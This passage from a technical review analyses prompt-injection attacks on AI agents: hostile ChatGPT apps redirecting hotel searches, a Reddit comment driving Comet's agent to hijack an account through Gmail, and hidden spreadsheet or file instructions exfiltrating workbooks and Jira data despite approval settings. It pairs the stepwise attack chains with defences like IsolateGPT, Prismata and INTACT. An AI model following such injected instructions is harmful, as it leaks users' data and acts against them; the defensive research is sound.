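Earlier attacks had the first two properties to some degree. The instructions that Greshake and colleagues injected usually lasted for the rest of the conversation, and Rehberger's hostile web page in 2023 worked through Zapier. The third property is the larger change, because an app's developer has an approved way to write to the model and doesn't have to wait for the model to open a hostile page.

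When the researchers had one app try to call another app's tool directly, ChatGPT returned an error every time. Only the model can call all the connected apps, so a hostile app has to get the model to make the call. This makes the model a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its access on an attacker's behalf.

The researchers also found that the message function accepted settings missing from OpenAI's documentation. One gives an app's message the same priority as OpenAI's own system messages, and another hides the message from the visible chat. The basic attack works without these settings, but they make it stronger and harder to notice. No outside developer used either setting in the apps whose code the researchers could analyse, but both were still available to every connected app in May 2026.

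OpenAI reviews apps before listing them in its store. However, an app can build its messages while it is running, using text from the developer's server that the developer can change after the review. A reviewer might see a harmless request to summarise some results, while users later get a different message.

### The Tokyo and Osaka experiment

To test the attack, the researchers wrote a hostile app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that finds hotels. They ran both in their own accounts and never published them. The hotel app had a single tool, whose first input was a location, so the researchers could easily see whether the attack had changed the request.

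1. The user asks the attractions app for viewpoints near Tokyo. The app returns a genuine list. It also posts a message telling the model that the user really needs to go to Osaka, and that any later hotel search should be for Osaka.
2. The model answers the message with a harmless closing remark, and the conversation moves on.
3. The user asks for hotels. The model calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location, and the app correctly returns hotels in Osaka.

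In a second style of attack, the message contains an instruction for the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hasn't asked for a hotel. The user is more likely to notice this, but it could do more damage if the app being called can make bookings or send messages.

The researchers tried both styles on six models available in ChatGPT in May 2026, from o3 to GPT 5.5 Thinking, and both worked on all six. GPT 5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it treated the app's message as coming from the user, so the researchers wrote it as if the user were correcting herself.

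The researchers ran several fresh chats for each model and each style, but their table of results contains only ticks, which could mean that the attack worked every time or only in some of the chats. The experiment therefore shows that the attack was possible on all six models, but not how often it would succeed. OpenAI has since released newer models.

On GPT 5.5 Thinking, the researchers tried several other ways to get an instruction into the context. An instruction in the description of an app's tool influenced the model. So did one in a quoted reply that the app placed above the user's text box, although the user had to press "send" first. Instructions in the structured data that an app returned also reached the model, but it did not follow any of the versions they tried.

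The researchers oppose removing the message function, partly because apps need it and partly because an attacker could use an app's ordinary results instead. But in their own tests, attacks through ordinary results worked much less well on this model. Someone may yet find wording that works, but for now removing or restricting the message function would probably help more than they suggest.

### What the tests did not measure

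In these tests, one app manipulated the requests that the model made to another, but no private data went to an attacker. Wang and colleagues name data theft as a possible consequence. For example, a hostile message might contain instructions to include the latest hotel booking in the model's next summary and email the summary to a stranger. The researchers leave measuring such attacks to future work.

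A hostile app could steal data without using a picture or a web link. When the model calls an app's tool, the inputs go to the developer's server, so the app could try to make the model call its tool with another app's data, which the model already has access to. A model that follows an instruction to change the city in a hotel search may still not follow one to pass on a booking confirmation, so success with the first is only weak evidence that the second would work.

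A proper test would plant an invented secret only in the harmless app's results. The hostile app's server would record every input it received, and a theft would count only if the secret arrived there. The test would have to keep ChatGPT's app sandbox and consent requests switched on, and record what the user saw. It would also need enough chats with each model to calculate a success rate.

The same conversations would also have to run without the hostile message. Models sometimes pass on data without being attacked, and a test without this comparison could wrongly blame an attacker. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a user gave her medical details to an app that booked doctors' appointments. When she later asked for a flight, the travel app requested any personal information already on record, and the model told it about her heart surgery.

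In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) ran a similar test on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two collections of software for building AI agents. For each tool, their program generated a hostile companion presented as necessary for using it. One supposedly put search terms into the form that a YouTube search tool required. The agent called the hostile companion just before or after the genuine tool for at least 75 per cent of the 66 tools, and for 72 per cent of those, the companion collected data it should not have had. That is a little over half of all the tools tested. These figures measure the share of tools that an attacker could exploit, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers also used their own agents, which lacked any protections that ChatGPT may add.

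### OpenAI's response

Wang and colleagues reported the message function and its undocumented settings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. The programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. According to the researchers, it had a category for attacks that steal data but none for one app interfering with another. A report showing successful data theft might have received a different answer.

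OpenAI's position is easier to defend for the shared context than for the undocumented settings. An app that can contribute to a conversation can try to mislead the model, and OpenAI can't prevent that entirely without giving up the ability to combine apps. The settings, however, are ordinary software that OpenAI could remove from outside apps without losing any documented feature, and Wang and colleagues recommend doing so immediately.

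They also suggest showing every message from an app in the chat, with the app's name beside it. A third measure would make ChatGPT ask the user before calling an app if a different app was the last to add something to the context. This would hinder the second style of attack, but it would also interrupt the user who only wanted to add her flight to her calendar.

### Separate contexts and a mediator

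As a long-term remedy, Wang and colleagues propose giving each app its own context. The conversation the user sees would remain the main context. When the user needs an app, the main model would summarize the relevant part of the conversation and start a separate context from that summary. The app could post messages only in that separate context. A *mediator* would inspect the app's result before it entered the main context.

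With this design, the experiment's message about Osaka would have stayed in the attractions app's context, and the later hotel search would have been for Tokyo. The design should also make theft harder, because the attractions app would see only what the main model included in its summary. To steal the hotel booking, the app would have to get an instruction past the mediator and then get the model to include the booking in a later summary.

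Mediation is difficult because the mediator has to read free text. Wang and colleagues compare the mediator with the core of an operating system such as Android, which passes messages between the apps on a phone. Android can check who is sending a message and whether that app has permission without interpreting the contents. In ChatGPT, if the attractions app adds to its list of viewpoints a remark that the user prefers Osaka, the mediator has to understand the remark to judge whether it belongs there. In practice the mediator would have to be a language model, which could act on the remark while checking it.

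In support, they cite a mathematical proof that, for any behaviour a model has a non-zero chance of producing, some prompt exists that can trigger it. They also cite an experiment in which no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing "purple". This is good evidence that a mediator can't offer a guarantee. It is weaker evidence of how often an attacker would get through, since the proof doesn't show that an app's developer could find the right prompt. The researchers accept that separate contexts would reduce the risk.

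### IsolateGPT

IsolateGPT, a working prototype of this kind of design, is older than ChatGPT Apps. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, who had proposed a sandbox for each plug-in in 2023, helped build it. IsolateGPT gives each app its own memory and copy of the language model. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and supplies the data the app needs.

If a user wants to email a file from her cloud drive, the email app's model sends a request to the hub, which passes it to the drive app. Software with no language model carries these messages in formats the apps declared beforehand. The user has to approve the exchange unless she has given lasting permission, and the hub warns her if the request doesn't fit the plan the hub made at the start.

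Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 simulated attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. In 544 of them, the attacker tried to steal one app's data through another. About a third of these succeeded on the system without isolation. On IsolateGPT, about 15 per cent led to a permission request, which always included a warning, and the attacker could succeed only if the user approved the request. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would approve.

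Isolation made answers slower, but did not make them less accurate when apps were involved. For about three-quarters of the requests tested, IsolateGPT took less than 30 per cent longer than the other system. On average, the delay was greatest for requests involving several apps, where sharing is most useful.

| Kind of request | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
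| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps, working independently | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps, exchanging data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

These times exclude the user's thinking time, because the researchers had the software approve every permission request automatically. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, the model also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues hadn't optimised their prototype, and they expect faster and cheaper models to reduce both the running time and the expense.

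IsolateGPT partly avoids the problem of free text by checking formats. If an app has declared that it will return a date or a whole number, the software can reject anything else. This is a good way to block instructions, which don't fit into those formats, but it is much less useful for protecting secrets. Marta's price limit of 640 euros is a valid whole number, so a format check would let it through to a hostile app. When apps need to exchange free text, IsolateGPT relies on the user to inspect it.

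### Steering the hub

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed that an app could mislead IsolateGPT's hub. Wu and colleagues had invented two taxi apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and reported that isolation stopped Quick Ride from inflating Metro Hail's fare. The *ACE* researchers used the same apps and got IsolateGPT to report an inflated Metro Hail fare. The instruction that caused this was in Quick Ride's reply, which a language model in the hub read while deciding what to do next. Wang and colleagues describe this weakness in a mediator.

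In another attack, an app's reply made the hub stop the task before calling the second app. In a third, Quick Ride's description caused the hub to leave out Metro Hail. Wu and colleagues had assumed somebody would check the descriptions before the apps reached a store. As in the Osaka experiment, all three attacks interfered with another app's work but stole no data.

*ACE* proposes planning the task before the model reads anything written by an app. A model writes a short program from the user's request alone, with placeholders for the apps. For a request to summarise a document, the program has three steps, which load the document, summarise it and display the result. The system then looks for an installed app to fill each placeholder. It judges each candidate separately, so an app can't use its description to exclude a competitor. It also checks the finished plan against rules about which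 data may go to which app. While the program runs, an app's reply can supply a value but can't add a step.

The researchers report that this stopped their own three attacks and every attack in a standard set. But their system handles only one request at a time, and they leave longer conversations to future work. In ChatGPT, a user who mentioned Tokyo several turns earlier might ask for hotels without naming the city. The planner would then need to read the earlier conversation and separate the user's words from anything the apps had added.

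### Apps that change after approval

All these designs depend at some point on a person or company approving an app, and the app may change afterwards. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (roughly, "Think you know what rights you gave your AI agent?") that a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks. The report is based on PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which supports a narrower claim.

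PromptArmor followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37 per cent, had changed. Developers added 1,686 tools, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and altered the inputs of 664 tools, but connectors requested only 86 new permissions from the services they used. Of the 2,517 connectors, only 21, or fewer than one in a hundred, had been read-only and gained a tool that could create, edit or delete content.

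Some very popular services were among the few whose connectors changed a lot. Slack's connector went from one permission to 34, Brex's gained 16 and Dropbox's gained eight. If PromptArmor counted each new permission once, those three connectors account for 57 of the 86. Dropbox's connector also went from eight tools to 24. Ten of the 24 could write data, up from three, and four could do something OpenAI classes as destructive, such as deleting or overwriting a file. A company that approved the Dropbox connector in May approved a much less powerful version than the one its employees were using at the end of June.

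The changes in wording may matter as much for context poisoning as the changes in permissions. During those weeks ChatGPT introduced a field that lets connectors add instructions directly to the model's context. No connector used it in early May, but 283 did by the end of June. Most used it to help the model operate the connector properly. PromptArmor gives Aleph as an example of a more doubtful use. Aleph's connector includes an instruction for the model to send feedback to the developer whenever a tool gives poor results, and that feedback could include the data the user was working on. PromptArmor doesn't report that any private data leaked this way, or that Aleph intended it to.

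In Wang and colleagues' tests, tool descriptions could still influence GPT 5.5 Thinking, as plug-in descriptions had influenced ChatGPT in 2023. A developer can therefore change what the model does by rewriting a description after approval, without asking for new permission.

Antipov also reports that PromptArmor examined 487 Claude connectors and found that 189 could pass requests on to other AI companies. For instance, a search for a meeting through Zoom's connector may reach outside models that Zoom uses. The user has approved Zoom but may not know who else receives the request.

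PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, which is a reason to be careful with its headline figure of one change every nine minutes. That is an average across thousands of connectors, and a reworded description counts as much as a new power to delete files. But PromptArmor's complaint that changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent applies even to the few serious ones. Wang and colleagues want apps to declare what access to other apps they need when they apply to the store, and to ask the user again when they use that access. This would have protected a Dropbox user in June only if ChatGPT had also kept the sixteen additional tools switched off until she approved them.

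## Browser agents: from a comment on one site to an account on another

A *browser agent* operates a web browser on the user's behalf, opening pages, clicking and typing. It can use every site where she is logged in, without her having to connect each service as she would in ChatGPT. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how a stranger could exploit that access through a comment on Reddit, a public discussion site. They tested Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

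1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers the text until a reader clicks it.
2. The user opens the discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarising a page. Comet gives its model part of the page, including the covered text, without marking it off from the user's request.
3. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads her email address.
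4. It starts a new login to Perplexity with that email address, using a variant of the site's web address that the browser treats as a different site. Perplexity emails her a one-time code.
5. The agent opens Gmail, where she is already logged in, and reads the code.
6. It posts her email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment. The attacker can now take over her Perplexity account.

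The user does nothing after clicking the summary button. The attacker doesn't need a server, because the stolen data appears in a public discussion. OpenAI's check on addresses would not help much here, since the private data is in the text of the reply.

### Acting as the user on every site

The same-origin policy stops a script on Reddit from reading the user's Gmail. It doesn't stop Comet's agent, which opens Gmail in the user's browser with her login and can read the same mail she can. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the policy is "effectively useless" once an agent follows a page's instructions.

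Iqbal (2026) writes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that agents weaken two other protections. First, websites remove code from comments before displaying them, so that a comment can't run as a script in another reader's browser. A sentence in plain English contains no code, so it passes through unchanged. Second, browsers rely on a person being present. They wait for a click before letting a page open a pop-up, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's name in the address bar. When an agent controls the browser, the agent supplies the clicks, and there may be nobody looking at the address bar.

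Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating the user's request from the page's text, checking each proposed action against the request, and asking the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. They also want browsers to keep agent mode separate from ordinary browsing. That last measure would have been the simplest remedy for the Reddit attack, because summarizing a page doesn't require opening a mailbox.

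### An incomplete fix

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first repair, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A further test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave then tested Comet again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and reported it again. Brave's account mentions no later fix and names no victims.

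PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* says that several organisations reported serious flaws in Comet between August and October. Sahib argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed an industry-wide problem, and says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. It was often unclear whether vendors had fixed the flaws. When Willison (2025) wrote about two of the later ones that October, he could not tell from Brave's post.

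### Chrome's lists of permitted sites

In December 2025 Google described a design that limits the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser to sites relevant to the user's task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* explains that each task has separate lists of sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also act. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) gives product listings on a shopping site as an example of content the agent may read.

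TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* quotes Google as saying that the browser can enforce part of this itself, by not sending the model data from sites outside the readable list. If the browser withholds an email this way, a misled model can't leak it.

Under this design, an agent summarising a Reddit discussion should need access only to Reddit. The Comet attack would fail at the third step, because the agent would not have access to the user's Perplexity account page. If Reddit were read-only, the agent could not post the reply either.

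A task that needs two sites is harder to protect. Suppose Marta asks the agent to find a supplier's offer in her webmail and compare it with the prices on the supplier's website. Both sites have to be on the list. The browser could stop the agent from filling in forms on the supplier's site, but site lists alone would not stop it from leaking data through its choice of which pages to open, as in the ZombieAgent attack.

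Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. 9to5Google reports that the critic receives only a description of the proposed action, with no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. After repeated failures, the agent returns control to the user. The agent needs the user's approval for sensitive actions such as payments.

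daily.dev's *Architecting security for agentic capabilities in Chrome* reports that Google continuously runs automated attacks against the agent and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for security flaws they can demonstrate. Both can uncover weaknesses, but neither shows how often an attack would succeed. Google claims only to make attacks difficult and costly.

### Strangers' text on a trusted site

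An agent that is allowed to visit Reddit can also read whatever people comment there. In *IPI-proxy*, Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) built a tool for testing agents that companies restrict to approved sites. They point out that any comment field, wiki page or third-party widget on such a site can carry hidden instructions. The whole attack can also take place on one site. For example, a product review could instruct a shopping agent to post the user's card details in a reply.

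Advertisers and other outside companies also add text to the shop's page. According to Iqbal, Chrome's agent hides embedded frames (small pages within the page) that come from sites unrelated to the task. But an outside company's script can also write text directly into the shop's page, and the browser then treats that text as the shop's.

In July, Villa and Tan (2026) described *Prismata*, software they developed at Berkeley to tackle this problem within the page. It sits between the browser and the agent, tries to identify who wrote each part of a page, and removes or disables the parts the task doesn't need.

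A web page is a tree of elements nested inside one another. A shop's page might contain a reviews section, which contains a review, which contains text and a "reply" button. The *path* to the button consists of all the elements that enclose it. Prismata uses these paths to limit how much of the page a model sees when it makes a decision.

1. One model reads the user's request and nothing from the page. It decides which authors' content the task requires. Prismata distinguishes the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers.
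2. Another model labels the page from the outside in. It sees an element and its path, but not what the element contains. If it reaches a section headed "Reviews", Prismata labels everything inside as user content without showing it to the model. Nothing further in can regain the developer's level of trust.
3. For each button, link and text field, a model sees the user's request, the element and its path. It decides whether the task needs that element.
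4. Ordinary software enforces the results. It removes unneeded material, makes needed outside content read-only, and rejects any attempt to click a disabled element.

Steps 2 and 3 each assign a permission to the element, and the stricter one applies. If *e* is the element, the rule is

permission(*e*) = min(permission from author label, permission from task check).

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a bow tie, and a review contains an instruction to reset her password. The review isn't on the path to the account settings, so it isn't in the input of the model that judges the settings button. That model can determine that buying a bow tie doesn't require the account settings, and Prismata disables the button. An attacker's text can influence both decisions only if it lies on the path to the element and nothing before it indicates that outsiders' content is about to begin.

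### What Prismata blocked

Villa and Tan tested Prismata in WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites that includes a shop and a forum. GPT-5.4 mini operated the browser, and they ran each experiment three times. They placed hostile pop-ups on the pages and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with one.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
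|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a false shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Claims the task is finished | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to drop its task | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about a ninth of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. It also raised the cost of running the models on 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused labels from similar pages.

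Pop-ups are a favourable test for Prismata because few tasks need an advertisement, so the software can remove it. The test also measured clicks, not stolen data. Another set of attacks was closer to the Comet case and included an attempt to change the email address on the user's account. None of the 42 complete attacks succeeded with Prismata, but only one succeeded without it, so Prismata had little to prevent.

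### The paths left exposed

Prismata depends on text from outsiders rarely enclosing a button or link. To check this, Villa and Tan examined 5,664 pages, half from popular public sites and half from recordings of people carrying out tasks online. Language models identified 90,408 pieces of content from users, hosted parties or external parties. Of these, 1,086 (1.2 per cent) enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those had a warning sign earlier on the path, such as a heading.

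Those 94 cases are about 0.1 per cent of all the outside content. Villa and Tan exclude 79 ordinary links because following a link on a well-built site changes nothing, which reduces the figure to 0.017 per cent. Excluding them makes sense for attacks that reset a password, but less sense for leaks, since ZombieAgent took data just by opening links. The fairer figure here is therefore 0.1 per cent.

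The 94 cases make up 0.1 per cent of the 90,408 pieces of outside content, but that share is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Most of the pieces were nowhere near a button, whereas an attacker can look for a site whose layout puts comments in an exposed position. The 94 cases were on at most 94 of the 5,664 pages, or 1.7 per cent. In those places the attacker still has to mislead the labelling model. The count is also only right if language models identified the outside content correctly.

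Prismata handles only text, so it doesn't protect an agent that reads instructions in a picture. It can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires. If the user wants the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read the reviews, and a fake review can influence its choice. Prismata also assumes that the site itself is honest. Iqbal cites an experiment in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it entered the user's saved card details and completed the purchase without asking.

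Prismata might stop only part of the Comet attack. The agent needs the comments to summarise a Reddit discussion, so Prismata would leave them readable, and the model might still follow the hostile one. Prismata should disable the reply box, which a summary doesn't need, but it only checks actions on page elements. An agent that could also enter a web address directly might still open Gmail, or send the code to the attacker's server by opening an address there that contains it. Blocking those actions would require a list of sites like Chrome's or a check on addresses.

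### Deciding one element at a time

Iqbal, who had worked on IsolateGPT, proposed a different design in October 2026. His system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element of a page, so it does not have to infer the author from headings and names. It also uses the browser's own information about what each element can do, such as the fact that a link can open a page but a paragraph of text cannot.

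The records matter because the browser's usual method misses many third-party elements. On 1,270 real pages, it attributed 58.7 per cent of them to the site itself, including about nine in ten of those that accept typed text. Chrome's check on frames would let such elements through as the site's own content.

INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, together with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far, which contains no text from other elements. If a note contains an instruction to click a button elsewhere, the model can't follow it, because it can choose an action only for the note, and software rejects a click on plain text. INTACT asks the user before acting on any third-party element.

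Iqbal tested the design on 1,091 real pages, with a model he had instructed to obey any injected command. When the model saw the whole page at once, it followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent got as far as a request for the user's consent. These figures are not comparable with Prismata's 0.7 per cent, because that figure counts an agent's clicks and comes from a model that was not instructed to obey attackers.

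Half of the attacks resembled data theft. In these 546 cases, a planted text box carried a request to fill it with text from elsewhere on the page. The model that received the whole page copied the text in 345 cases, or 63 per cent. INTACT's model copied it in none, because it never received the text and the box together. Iqbal also built a checkout page whose payment provider had hidden an extra box for the contents of the cart. The whole-page model typed in the names of both products, although the user had only asked it to pay.

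This isolation raised the median planning time from 2.5 seconds to 83. Iqbal estimates that making decisions in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version. The model also can't compare values in different elements, so INTACT would have trouble finding the cheapest steel on a page if Marta asked for it. A language model judged that isolation lost needed functions on 3.7 per cent of tasks, but it assessed only the plans, which nobody carried out.

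Consent requests would be infrequent in normal use, arising in 112 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack. Iqbal did not test whether users would refuse requests caused by an attack.

INTACT is strongest against advertisers and embedded services, while Prismata is also designed to recognise a site's own users. Iqbal assumes the site is honest and trusts whatever its servers deliver, which would presumably include a comment on Reddit. The agent could then click a link in that comment without a consent request. He also excludes attacks that span several pages, and his test tasks included no summaries. Brave's attack on Comet began with a summary and continued across three sites, so neither INTACT's results nor Prismata's show how well the design would stop it.

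### Hidden instructions on real pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. The pages came from an October 2025 collection by Common Crawl, which archives the public web. After discarding matches that only discussed prompt injection, such as security articles, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

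Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of these instructions. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that others had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements. Comments and other user posts, the route used against Comet, accounted for 1.8 per cent and appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million.

To classify what these instructions aimed to do, the researchers added instructions found through two other search services, for a total of 15,387. An instruction could have several aims. The largest group, 8,894, aimed to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. The researchers also counted 4,093 that aimed to protect personal information or copyright, 3,096 that aimed to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 that aimed to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 aimed to extract data, nine by asking for the AI system's own hidden instructions and four by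 asking for secrets.

Most of the injected instructions were also ineffective in a simple test. The researchers gave 100 of the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials when they received plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received the page's code. Small models complied most often, in 8 per cent of plain-text trials. About 87 per cent of the instructions were invisible to human readers, and plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would go on to open a mailbox.

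Google also scanned Common Crawl. daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild* reports that Google found mostly unsophisticated attempts, although malicious ones rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it saw few advanced attacks, such as the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

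Both scans could easily miss an attack like the one on Comet. Google left social media for a separate study, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that Common Crawl may underrepresent it. Both also searched for known patterns. Khodayari and colleagues' search phrases include blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, and probably wouldn't match text disguised as an ordinary request, like the EchoLeak email. A site could also show hostile text only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page.

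## Workplace assistants: spreadsheets, project files and link previews

Hostile text can also reach an assistant in ordinary office material, such as a supplier's spreadsheet or a downloaded guide. In 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published three demonstrations of this with workplace assistants. In each, a safeguard covered one part of the product, but the data leaked through another.

PromptArmor ran these demonstrations itself. Other researchers have confirmed parts of two of them, but nobody else appears to have published a test of the first, which involved Google Sheets.

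### Approval for edits in ChatGPT for Google Sheets

OpenAI's extension for Google Sheets adds a ChatGPT sidebar where users can ask the model to build or change things in their spreadsheet. It had more than 185,000 downloads in its first month. The "Apply edits automatically" setting controls whether ChatGPT needs the user's approval before it acts. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack that worked even with this setting off.

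1. The user is working on a confidential financial model. She imports a set of outside data, which contains instructions in white text.
2. She asks ChatGPT to help integrate the new data into her model.
3. ChatGPT reads the imported sheet, follows the hidden instructions and runs a script that the attacker controls.
4. The script sends the financial model to the attacker's server.
5. The script finds a link to a budget workbook in the stolen data and takes that workbook too. It keeps following links in this way until it has taken 12 workbooks.

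The approval setting covered edits that ChatGPT made in the ordinary way, but not running a script. PromptArmor says that the attacker's scripts could also edit workbooks, so the setting seems to have allowed some edits without approval. A user who read the setting literally might not expect it to apply to a script that only copies cells to an outside server, because copying changes nothing in the workbook.

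The script could open other workbooks because it ran with the permissions the user had given the extension. The model only had to start the script, and after the third step the attack no longer depended on the model. Clicking "stop" in the sidebar did not halt a script that was already running. In ShadowLeak, by contrast, the model had to carry out every step itself and could refuse or make a mistake at any point.

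The script could also cover the sidebar with a fake copy. The attacker could use the copy to record the user's prompts, or to ask her to reconnect other services or enter her OpenAI password. If she noticed something odd and asked ChatGPT about it, she might be writing to the attacker.

Approval has failed in other ways in similar products. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* describes three other arrangements, which the table lists after the one in ChatGPT for Google Sheets:

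| Assistant | When it asked for approval | Weakness | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Before edits, if the user chose this | Scripts ran without approval | Automated reply only, by 27 May 2026 |
| Claude for Excel, first beta | Before adding a "visualization" | The screen hid the web address involved | Anthropic improved the screen |
| GPT for Excel and Sheets | Once per session | One approval allowed later edits too | None reported |
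| Ramp Sheets AI | Never | The assistant inserted formulas unasked | Ramp fixed the flaw on 16 March 2026 |

In the attacks on Claude and Ramp, adding a formula to the spreadsheet was enough to leak the data. Spreadsheet programs have formulas that load a picture from a web address, and the address can include the contents of other cells. Suppose Marta keeps her price limit in a workbook and imports a supplier's price list that contains a hidden instruction. If the assistant asks whether it may add a visualization, she has no reason to refuse. To judge the request, she needs to see the whole formula and know that it will contact an outside server as soon as it is in the cell.

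PromptArmor reported the Google Sheets flaw to OpenAI on 8 May and received an automated reply. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, then published its findings on 27 May, reporting no fix and no victims. Nineteen days is a short time for a repair, since even Microsoft's quickest ReLeak fix took at least four weeks. But PromptArmor says nobody at OpenAI answered, so it had little reason to think waiting would help.

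Administrators can control access to the extension in OpenAI's workspace settings. Before allowing it, they could have checked which permissions it requested and whether ChatGPT could run scripts with them. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI's documentation did not mention such scripts, so administrators would have had to test the extension themselves. They could have used an account containing only invented data, turned on approvals, asked for tasks beyond simple edits, and noted which ones ran without an approval prompt.

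### Web search switched off in Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work in "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both, along with any other services the company has connected. In February 2026, Atlassian's *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents* announced web search for agents, which are customised versions of the assistant. It said that if an administrator had disabled web search for the organisation, these agents would "stay strictly internal".

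PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how data could still get out. A user uploads a guide to managing pending work, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's server, and opens that address without asking her. If she returns to the chat later, she sees Rovo's suggestions for her tickets but no sign that it opened the address.

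The attack worked even with web search disabled for the whole organisation, because that setting removed Rovo's tool for searching the web but not its separate tool for opening a page.

An administrator might switch off web search to keep unreliable pages out of Rovo's answers or to stop company information from leaking. The setting partly achieves the first aim, although an uploaded file can still contain hostile text. It does much less to stop leaks, because any tool that contacts an outside server can send data to it. To prevent leaks, the administrator would have to find every part of Rovo that makes such requests, including the chat window. PromptArmor notes that Rovo also displayed images from outside addresses, which is how EchoLeak got data out of Copilot, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack on Rovo using an image.

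Checking the address before Rovo opened it would have been a more direct defense. PromptArmor found nothing to stop Rovo from opening an address it had just composed. OpenAI's index of public pages and Anthropic's rule for Claude both block this, so either should have stopped the attack whether or not web search was on.

The security company Varonis independently found that Rovo could leak internal data. In the attack described in *RovoBlast* (2026), the victim clicks a link that opens Rovo with the attacker's prompt already in it, much as in Varonis' earlier Reprompt attack on Copilot. Varonis highlighted Rovo's research agent, which can visit a series of websites on its own, as a way to send the data out.

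Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for Atlassian, also has a report of what appears to be the same flaw. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration*, loacker describes obtaining a private access key from a Confluence page by having Rovo look up a picture at an address that contained the key. Atlassian, which received the report on 4 November 2025, accepted it and paid $6,000. It deployed a fix on 8 July 2026.

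This is good evidence that an attacker could make Rovo send internal data to an outside server. It does not confirm that the attack worked with web search disabled, a finding that The Hacker News (2026) attributes to PromptArmor alone. The Hacker News also objects to PromptArmor calling the attack "zero-click", since the user has to give Rovo the hostile file and then make a request. Rovo then sends the data without the user's involvement.

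Atlassian's July fix stops a link from running a prompt in Rovo, but it would not by itself stop Rovo from reading a file containing hostile instructions or opening an address it has composed. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable when it published its findings on 5 August. It had reported the problem on 23 May and received a case number, but says Atlassian did not respond to its later messages. On 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reported an actual theft.

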